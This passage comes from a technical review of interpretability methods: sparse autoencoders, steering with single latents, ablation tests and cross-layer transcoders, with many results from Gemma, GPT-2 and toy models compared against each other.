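Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the F1 score to measure whether latents fire at the right times. The score is 1 when a latent is perfect, and it falls when the latent fires without its feature or misses an occurrence of it. The best dictionaries reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes, which learn from labeled examples, reached 0.974 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained information about the features that the dictionaries lost or blurred.

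Better reconstruction did not mean better features. Matryoshka dictionaries had poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance, but its latents matched the true features badly. This design picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its feature scores fell, because it had learned to exploit the accidental overlaps between directions.

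A dictionary with wrong features can even have lower squared error than one with the right features. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the same two researchers compared trained dictionaries with one they built by hand from a toy model's true features. When they allowed fewer active latents than there were features present, the trained dictionaries had lower squared error, although their latents bore little resemblance to the true features.

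Suppose two features at right angles are both present at strength 1, and only one latent may fire. A dictionary with one latent per feature can reconstruct only one of them, for a squared error of 1. A latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct both, for an error of 0. If the two features often occur together, learning the blended latent can therefore reduce the dictionary's average reconstruction error.

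Training on KL wouldn't remove this incentive to blend features if both affect the output, because one blended latent would still preserve more of the output than one pure latent. If only one of them affects the output, including the other doesn't reduce the KL loss. When a feature that affects the output often occurs alongside one that doesn't, training on KL might therefore produce a purer latent for the first. A test with planted features could check this.

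### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

*Sanity Checks* then tested whether the usual scores reveal when a dictionary has learned poor features. It trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. A "frozen decoder" dictionary keeps its random decoder directions and learns only when to use each one. A "frozen encoder" dictionary keeps its random encoder directions and learns its thresholds and decoder. A "soft-frozen" dictionary can adjust its decoder, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

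Taking the best baseline for each test, the scores were close to those of full training: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. No single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
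|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across models, layers and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with three seeds each. So the scores respond to learning, but much less than one would hope.

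Calling these dictionaries "random" also understates how much they learned. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and in two of the three baselines the encoder trains freely. The soft-frozen decoder is also less constrained than it seems, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so the trained direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with a typical value of 0.02 by chance.

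The frozen encoder is the fairer test of whether good firing patterns have to be learned, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Soft-frozen dictionaries changed the network's output, measured by KL divergence, about as little as fully trained ReLU dictionaries did. A low KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary has found true features, and neither does a low squared error. However, all of these dictionaries were trained on squared error. Training dictionaries with frozen decoders on KL divergence instead would show how much the low divergence of end-to-end dictionaries depends on learning the right directions.

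### Latents that follow a grammar without controlling it

Artificial activations don't feed into a network, so they can't show whether a latent affects what a network does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers to generate text in artificial languages. The researchers didn't choose the directions in these networks, but they knew the rules that generated the text, so they knew which properties a network would need to track.

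They used three grammars. *Dyck-2* consists of matched brackets of two types, so generating a valid string requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. *Expr* consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, so it requires keeping count of the operands still to come. The third is a fragment of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech. The transformers each had two blocks, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid.

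The researchers trained dictionaries on the output of the first block to minimize squared reconstruction error. Some latents closely matched features of the grammar. In *Expr*, one fired when exactly one more expression would complete the string, with a correlation of 0.97. In English, latents matched adjectives (0.99) and adverbs (nearly 1.00).

Menon and colleagues tested whether these latents had any effect by clamping them, or holding them at a fixed value while the network generates text. They gave the *Expr* network unfinished strings that needed 1, 2, 4 or 8 more expressions and clamped the counting latent to its largest value, to zero, or to the negative of its largest value. The network generated exactly the right number of expressions every time. Clamping the adjective latent also barely changed the mix of words in the English output.

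Menon and colleagues conclude that most latents have no causal effect on the network's computation. But they tested only latents they could interpret, so their experiments don't establish what share of the whole dictionary has no effect. The result is still surprising, because a network that reliably finishes expressions must keep some kind of count. Perhaps other latents also carry the count, or the second block recomputes it from earlier tokens. Clamping one latent at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

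### A training term for causal latents

Their proposed remedy adds a third term to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. Let $g(z)$ be the logits that the network produces when the decoder turns latents $z$ back into an activation and the second block runs on the result. For each token, the method finds the token in the same string with the most similar latents, and draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The added term is the squared error between two vectors of logits:

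$$L_{\text{caus}} = \big\|\,g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2\big) - \big(\lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

If $\lambda$ is ½, the average of the two tokens' latents should give the average of their logits. The term therefore rewards latents that change the output smoothly and in proportion to their size.

With this term, clamping did have the predicted effects in English. Only nouns can follow adjectives in this grammar, and turning up an adjective latent made nouns more common. Clamping verb and adverb latents also shifted the output as expected from the grammar. The control was crude, because the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply when the mix of words moved far from normal.

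The method also lost features, producing interpretable latents for only three of the six parts of speech and none for the brackets or arithmetic expressions. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the reward for proportional effects, which favors features that act through the MLP over those that act through attention, because attention is much less linear. The words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb don't depend on its position in the sentence, but those that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the network has to use attention to determine. Matching brackets also requires looking back at earlier tokens.

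They tested this explanation by clamping an adjective latent and letting its effect pass through one route at a time. The change in the MLP's output alone reproduced almost the whole effect, while the change in the attention output alone barely altered the predictions.

This training term uses the network's output but, unlike end-to-end training, never compares it with the original network's prediction. It also rewards proportional effects, which KL divergence does not. The experiment therefore can't show what end-to-end training would miss, but it does show that training with a loss based on the output can miss features the output depends on, such as bracket depth.

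### Latents that never fire

Most tests with planted features count a feature as recovered if some decoder direction lies close to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked whether the matching latent fires when the feature is present. It used a toy network trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The network represents the 22 most important features well and drops the other 10. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations. One had 4 active latents and matched the features well. The other had 13 and was deliberately poor.

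For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the most similar decoder direction and presented the feature alone 500 times. In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matching latents (77%) never fired. In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 (9%) never fired, although their directions matched almost perfectly.

The paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. This seems to be a mistake, because the poor dictionary recovered only 11% of the features by that test, or two or three of the 22, and Bal names only one of the 17 silent latents as having passed it. In a rerun under stricter conditions, 18 features passed in the poor dictionary, and the latents for 3 of them (17%) never fired. The figure for the good dictionary stayed at 2 of 22. The poor dictionary's recovery rate rose from 11% to 82% with the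 same settings, which shows how much these numbers depend on a single training run.

Bal calls these cases "causally inert", meaning that the encoder fails to activate the matching latent. The network still uses all 22 features, because its output is a reconstruction of them. When Bal forced the silent latents of the good dictionary to act in the right direction, the output for the matching feature rose 203 and 310 times as much as the output for other features moved on average. With a causally quiet feature, by contrast, a latent may respond perfectly to the feature and still hardly affect the output.

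In the rerun, all five silent latents that passed the recovery test have the same explanation. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The usual test ignores the sign of the match, so a single latent counts as recovering both features, but the encoder can activate it for only one of them.

The dictionary may still represent the other feature, since Bal examined only the closest latent for each feature. Each feature is present 5% of the time, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no latent represented a feature, the squared error would rise by about 0.016, assuming the feature's direction has a length of about one. Two such features would add 0.032, but dictionaries with 4 active latents had an average error of only 0.011. Other latents therefore probably represent both features, and the matching rule selected the wrong ones. Counting only matches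 with the right sign would avoid most of this problem.

This is a small study by one researcher, with one seed per dictionary in the rerun. Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight example prompts each. Only seven concepts passed a lowered similarity threshold of 0.5, and the matching latent for one of the seven never fired.

### The experiment still to be done

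No published test seems to plant features and then train the same dictionary on squared error and on output KL. The existing set-ups each lack something that it would need:

| Set-up | What researchers know in advance | What follows the activation |
|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Feature directions and when each is present | Nothing |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Feature directions and when each is present | Nothing |
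| Menon and colleagues | The rules of the grammar, but no directions | A transformer block and next-token probabilities |
| Bal | Feature directions and when each is present | A layer that rebuilds the features |

If no network follows the activations, there is no output for a dictionary to preserve. Chanin left RAVEL out of a similar audit because it requires a real language model to intervene on. The simplest solution would be to attach a small fixed network to the activations of *SynthSAEBench* and have it produce next-token probabilities. The compute should be manageable, because training one dictionary on that data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

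The experimenters would need to set each feature's size, frequency and effect on the output separately. Otherwise a dictionary might miss a feature because it is rare, and they would wrongly conclude that it was missed because it had little effect on the output. Some features should have no effect, and some should matter only when another, rare feature is present. Setting an effect to zero is hard because overlapping directions interfere with each other, so a feature meant to have no effect would still change the output slightly. The experimenters should remove each feature in turn and measure how much the output changes.

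These tests would also have to score the dictionaries on when their latents fire, as well as on their decoder directions, because an end-to-end dictionary's directions can include components that don't affect the network's output. Both kinds of dictionary should have the same encoder design, training data and L0, and each should be trained with several seeds. A third group trained on KL plus same-layer squared error would show how much weight the squared error needs for the dictionaries to keep the quiet features.

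Even a clean result would not carry over directly to large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap, and that real models may represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. One finding that does transfer is that Matryoshka dictionaries have better features than their reconstruction suggests, which holds both in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests and on real models. TopK dictionaries recovered equally common features almost perfectly, but nothing similar appeared on Gemma-2-2B, where partly frozen TopK dictionaries stayed competitive with fully trained ones. Bal's opposite pairs are natural when a network has to fit 22 features into 8 dimensions, but they may be much rarer in a model with thousands of dimensions.

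In an artificial test, the experimenters decide how many features have no effect on the output. They can therefore learn whether a dictionary drops such features, but not how many a real model has. Only experiments on the model itself can measure that.

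## Interventions on individual latents

Training on behavior rewards a latent only for helping the network produce its original output. The latents of an end-to-end dictionary should therefore affect the output more than those of a reconstruction-trained one. Researchers can test this by changing one latent at a time and running the rest of the network.

### Pushing activations along a direction

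Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran this check on the layer-6 dictionaries of Braun and colleagues. They added a vector of length $\alpha$ along a chosen direction $d$ to each activation,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new next-token probabilities. They did this at every position in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens, and took the average. The length $\alpha$ ran from 0 to 101. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.

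The resulting KL divergence means little without a baseline. Earlier studies used random directions, with every direction equally likely. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the network responds more to those. Heimersheim and Mendel accounted for this by generating random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then pushing the original activation $x$ toward a generated one, $y$. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing along $y - x$ partly removes the original activation, which changes the output more than adding something new. Their improved baseline uses the difference between two generated activations, so it doesn't subtract $x$. It changed the output less than pushing along $y - x$ but more than a fully random direction.

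The new baseline also made the errors of ordinary dictionaries look less strange. Other researchers had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the output much more than adding a random error of the same length, and had called this pathological. At layer 6, the new baseline changed the output about as much as the reconstruction, but the match was worse at some other layers.

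With end-to-end dictionaries, by contrast, pushing activations along the reconstruction error had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the KL divergence rose steeply. Shrinkage probably explains this. The end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 returns vectors about 0.31 times as long as the originals, so most of its error points opposite to the activation. Pushing in that direction first shortens the activation, which layer normalization largely undoes, and eventually reverses it.

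### Weaker directions in a better dictionary

Lee and Heimersheim picked a random live latent that did not fire anywhere in the passage and pushed the activations along its decoder direction. Latents from every type of dictionary had more effect than fully random directions. Within each type, latents from dictionaries with a lower L0 had larger effects.

In a comparison of three dictionaries with similar L0 (30.9 for local, 27.5 for end-to-end and 31.4 for e2e+downstream), the end-to-end latents changed the output least. Local latents had more effect than e2e+downstream ones for short pushes, though the gap shrank as the pushes got longer.

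Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. To explain the result, they suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the activation space and so are more like random directions. Braun and colleagues did find these directions less crowded than local ones. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the training loss. Every decoder direction has length one and the $\|z\|_1$ penalty grows with a latent's strength, so training should favor directions that change the output a lot per unit of strength.

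The result is still compatible with the efficiency of end-to-end dictionaries, which preserve the network's performance with fewer than half as many active latents. Efficiency depends on the combined effect of latents on the tokens where they fire, whereas the experiment moved activations along a latent's direction in passages where that latent was inactive. A latent for film credits may affect the output strongly in film credits and very little in a recipe. The sampling rule also usually excluded common latents, which contribute much of a reconstruction, because a latent that fires in most passages is rarely eligible.

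Directions that strongly affect the model's output can even make a dictionary worse at preserving behavior, because a small error in a latent's strength changes the output more along such a direction. End-to-end reconstructions are much shorter than the original activations, so the same push along a latent changes their direction about three times as much. Lee and Heimersheim pushed the original, full-length activations, so they may have understated the effect these latents have within the dictionary's own reconstructions.

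Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that matching L0 also puts the end-to-end dictionary at a disadvantage. A local dictionary that preserved the output equally well would have a much higher L0. Latents in high-L0 dictionaries have weaker effects, so a comparison at equal loss would narrow the gap and might reverse it. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer an end-to-end dictionary for controlling a network with single latents.

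### Input features and output features

One difficulty is that many latents have little direct effect on the output, whatever the training objective. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly promote particular tokens, and scores every latent on both properties.

Both scores start from the *logit lens*, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the network uses to compute its final logits. The product shows which tokens the direction would promote if no later layer changed its effect, and Arad and colleagues keep the top 20. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.

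For the output score, they run the network on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent turned up minus $P$ without the change.

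The sample was 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Very few latents scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". Turning up a latent at layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

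Selecting latents by output score made steering much more effective. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain comes from choosing later layers, but selection also raised the average within the later layers, from about 0.8 to the same range of 1.1 to 1.4.

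They also tested the method on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which sparse autoencoders had steered badly. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept, and the benchmark combines the ratings with a harmonic mean. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
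| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold gain over the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Relative to Arad and colleagues' own rerun, selecting latents improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept. The higher average therefore covers only the concepts that have an effective latent, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all of them.

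### Selecting latents instead of retraining

Measuring each latent's effect after training and keeping the influential ones may therefore give an ordinary dictionary some of the expected benefits of training on behavior. Computing an output score takes one forward pass per latent. Gradient SAEs apply the same idea during training.

A latent's activations are a poor guide to whether to keep it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how their activations vary with the answer. Removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, but barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers chose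 this example after seeing their overall results, which support the same conclusion.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what happens when a latent is set to zero. One regresses the answer's log-probability on the latent's activation at the last token. The other uses the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activations, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Across dictionaries for four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing the latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the regression. The regression scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. For every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or regression.

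The gradient is a local measure, like the Fisher formula that predicted ablation effects so well in Picozzi's experiment. Its predictions were still useful when Guo and colleagues increased a latent by its largest observed activation, but at five times that increase, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

A direct measure of effect may be less important when latents have good labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled latents in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, then kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA did. They also filtered latents by output score, but removing this filter reduced performance only modestly. The tags are simpler than AxBench's original concepts, and prompting also scored better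 with them, so easier concepts account for some of the gain. They also found that L0 made little difference to steering, so the stronger effects of low-L0 latents in GPT-2 small may not make them more useful for control.

Selection can only choose among latents that the dictionary has learned, so no score will recover a small but influential feature that reconstruction training never found. Selection also doesn't reduce the number of latents needed to preserve the network's performance. Its advantage is that the rest of the dictionary stays available, including latents for features that hardly affect the output. No published study seems to have compared latents selected from a local dictionary with latents selected from an end-to-end one, a comparison that would show how much retraining adds.

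### Effects that change with the context

These scores give each latent a single number, but a latent may push the output in different directions on different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for three dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they took up to 64 texts on which it fired, removed the latent from the reconstruction, and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. If the latent worked like a fixed steering vector, these changes would all point in the same direction.

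They tested latents that help the model recall which country a city is in, excluding any with fewer than eight usable texts:

| Dictionary | Latents tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

Most of the remaining latents had effects too scattered to describe simply. The exact counts depend on the cutoffs Hoang and colleagues chose, but consistent directions are clearly rare.

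Of 239 latents that fire reliably when the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt, only 3 had one consistent direction. This makes sense because a latent that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. But when Hoang and colleagues removed nine of these latents together from the TopK dictionary, accuracy on a task of matching words to labels fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

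All three dictionaries were trained on reconstruction, and training on KL divergence would not obviously make the effects more consistent. KL divergence depends on how far the output moves in each text, so a latent can lower the loss while pushing the output toward different tokens in different texts. The extra loss term Menon and colleagues tried rewards proportional effects, but their method lost features that work through attention.

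Latents that respond to a single word should be the easiest case for this kind of intervention. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such latents one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the latent's own word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, this lowered the logit significantly more than removing random latents of similar strength did.

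Most of the effects were small. For common nouns, the average change in the logit was −0.063, and only 13% of latents changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers, the average was −0.522. In one set of Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the average drop was 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last quarter, but early latents had larger effects on the layers that followed. A latent for the current word may mainly affect which *other* words come next, which a test of only its own word's logit doesn't measure.

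Cho and colleagues also report large differences between families of dictionaries. They used the logit lens to read the word's rank at the layer where they removed the latent. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of latents in LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62 to 71% in GemmaScope dictionaries on the two Gemma 2 models. They interpret this stability as a sign that other latents make up for the missing one. But removing a component that was already small would also leave the rank unchanged. The two families were also trained on different language models, which could account for some of the difference.

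Comparisons on the same model suggest that the strength of a latent's effect can vary a good deal with details of training other than the objective. All of the dictionaries compared were trained on reconstruction. For 627 matched words, BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers than GemmaScope latents, which use JumpReLU. But in a smaller test that changed only the activation function, removing JumpReLU latents lowered the word's rank more than removing TopK latents did.

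### Latents that direct attention

A latent can also influence the network without promoting any recognizable group of tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer a latent's likely role from the network's weights, without running any text. They multiply its encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which tokens it responds to, and its decoder direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. They also multiply the decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next attention sublayer. The query product shows how the latent changes which earlier tokens a token attends to, and the key product shows how it changes how much later tokens attend to that token.

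Only about a quarter of latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries met the study's criteria for promoting a coherent group of tokens. Removing one of these latents changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a control latent active at the same position changed that token's logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. The comparison favors the coherent latents because it uses their own top tokens and the text that activates them most strongly. The study also matched controls on decoder length but not on activation strength, so some of the gap comes from removing a larger component.

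Liu and Deng also removed latents that their weight analysis linked to attention. For latents that affected a token's query, removal changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control. For latents that affected how much attention a token receives, the ratio was 9 to 37. Arad and colleagues' output score would miss many of these latents, because it counts only tokens that a latent promotes directly. Many of the middle-layer latents with low output scores may affect attention in this way.

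### What ablation can miss

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a latent matters, but a small effect does not prove that the latent or its feature is unimportant, because the network may hold the same information twice. Suppose two latents each raise the logit of "Paris" by 5, and the only other possible token has a logit of 0. "Paris" then has a probability of 0.99995. Removing either latent reduces it to 0.993, for a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. Removing both reduces it to 0.5, for a divergence of 0.69 nats, more than a hundred times as much. A researcher who removed one latent at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing latents in groups, as Hoang and colleagues did, can reveal such cases, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

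Later layers may also compensate for the missing component, an effect called *self-repair*. Layer normalization can do this automatically, because removing a component usually shortens the activation, and rescaling the activation to standard length then strengthens everything that remains. Self-repair makes a feature seem less important than it is when the network runs normally. The same-layer readings of Cho and colleagues can't detect self-repair because they are taken before later layers act.

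Researchers often keep the dictionary's reconstruction error in place when they remove a latent, so that only the latent changes. If the latent captures only half of a feature, the other half stays in the error and continues to affect the output. This could distort comparisons between the two training objectives, because dictionaries trained end-to-end have much larger reconstruction errors.

An intervention can also fail for technical reasons. Bal steered a toy network along a latent that pointed in the opposite direction to its feature. This pushed the output below zero, where the network's final ReLU set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the network used the feature.

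Measuring the output only at tokens where a latent fires would miss its effects on later tokens. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, about 30 to 37% of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a noticeable predicted effect on the answer even though the regression implied almost none. Nearly all of these latents were inactive at the last token and affected the answer from earlier ones. End-to-end training counts such effects because its loss covers every token in the passage.

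Finally, ablation results hold only for the texts and abilities that researchers test. An average can hide a large effect on a few rare tokens. Ablation may also affect one ability but not another that seems closely related. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single French latent in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French intact. Testing only comprehension would have missed this effect.

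## Replacing whole layers with dictionaries

The interventions described so far changed a few latents at one layer and left the rest of the network alone. Following a computation from input to output requires a dictionary at every layer, and researchers mostly use transcoders for this. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention sublayers.

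Errors matter more in a replacement model than in a model with a single dictionary. Each transcoder adds its error to the residual stream, which feeds every later layer. Later transcoders then receive activations unlike those they were trained on, so they may do worse than their training scores suggest. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, therefore needs two evaluations, one of how well each transcoder fits its own MLP and one of whole images generated with all 32 MLPs replaced.

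### Error nodes

A circuit here is a graph of the latents that produce some behavior and their influence on one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) prevents reconstruction errors from accumulating by including them in the graph. It writes each activation as the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, and treats $\epsilon$ as an *error node* alongside the latents. This leaves the network's output exactly the same, and the error node shows how much of an effect the dictionary fails to capture.

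Suppose the network has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers". Marks and colleagues estimate how its preference would change if one node took the value it has for the other phrase. If changing the error node shifts the preference from "is" to "are", the dictionary has missed some of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" used reconstruction-trained dictionaries for the MLPs, the attention sublayers and the residual stream. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the preference with neurons as nodes took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. But these comparisons favor the dictionaries, because they count each error node, the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct,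 as one node even though it is a whole vector that may contain many features.

Marks and colleagues therefore also removed the error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted both models, while removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less harm. This makes sense because everything one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, whereas an MLP's error node covers only what that MLP adds. But the error nodes weren't enough by themselves, since ablating a few of the circuit's latents eliminated the models' performance even with every error node left in place.

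Error nodes would be harder to interpret with pure end-to-end dictionaries, because their reconstructions can be so small that most of an activation remains in the error. The error node could then carry information that the latents also represent, so its large influence would not show that the dictionary had missed anything.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The best-known replacement models come from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that several layers strengthen. The training loss is the squared error of the MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty, with no term for the model's final output.

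The largest cross-layer transcoder trained for an 18-layer test model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and an average normalized error of 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ordinary per-layer transcoders matched less often.

Half is a better result than it sounds because Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original model was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of prompts drawn from a few chosen tasks. Because the prompts were selected so differently, comparing the two rates reveals little about which dictionary is better.

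To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model, which adds back the dictionary's reconstruction errors and holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. Its output matches the original model's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary is good. Their *replacement score* is more informative. It measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to these errors. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

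Nothing in the graph feeds into an error node, so an explanation cannot be traced back past one. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the latents for refusing.

A local replacement model can also respond to a change differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

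They hope that matching the activations at every layer, not just the output, will push the dictionary toward the original model's mechanisms. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, since a dictionary with zero squared error on its training text might still compute a different function.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example where this happens. A LessWrong post on the same work describes a hand-built, two-layer network with four true-or-false inputs. The first layer computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, whereas the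 original network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers counts as length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents that each write one of those vectors count as 2. Per-layer transcoders don't allow this shortcut because each writes only to its own layer.

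The evidence from real models is indirect. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This is what we would expect if early latents were computing what the model computes in later layers, but nobody knows the true circuits. The example does show that a high match rate isn't enough to establish that a circuit is right. *Agent Memory* relies on a high match rate in this way when it uses its 98.7% match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in its smallest model.

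### Transcoders trained on the output

If a squared-error loss lets a replacement model compute things differently from the original, a loss on the output alone should allow this even more. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their main purpose was to promote their own rival method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces and trains them so that removing any combination of the pieces that aren't needed for a given input leaves the output unchanged.

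Bushnaq and colleagues first compared VPD with transcoders trained on squared error, replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. They concede that the comparison was arguably unfair, because VPD trains on the model's output and these transcoders did not. They therefore trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on output KL divergence, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents.

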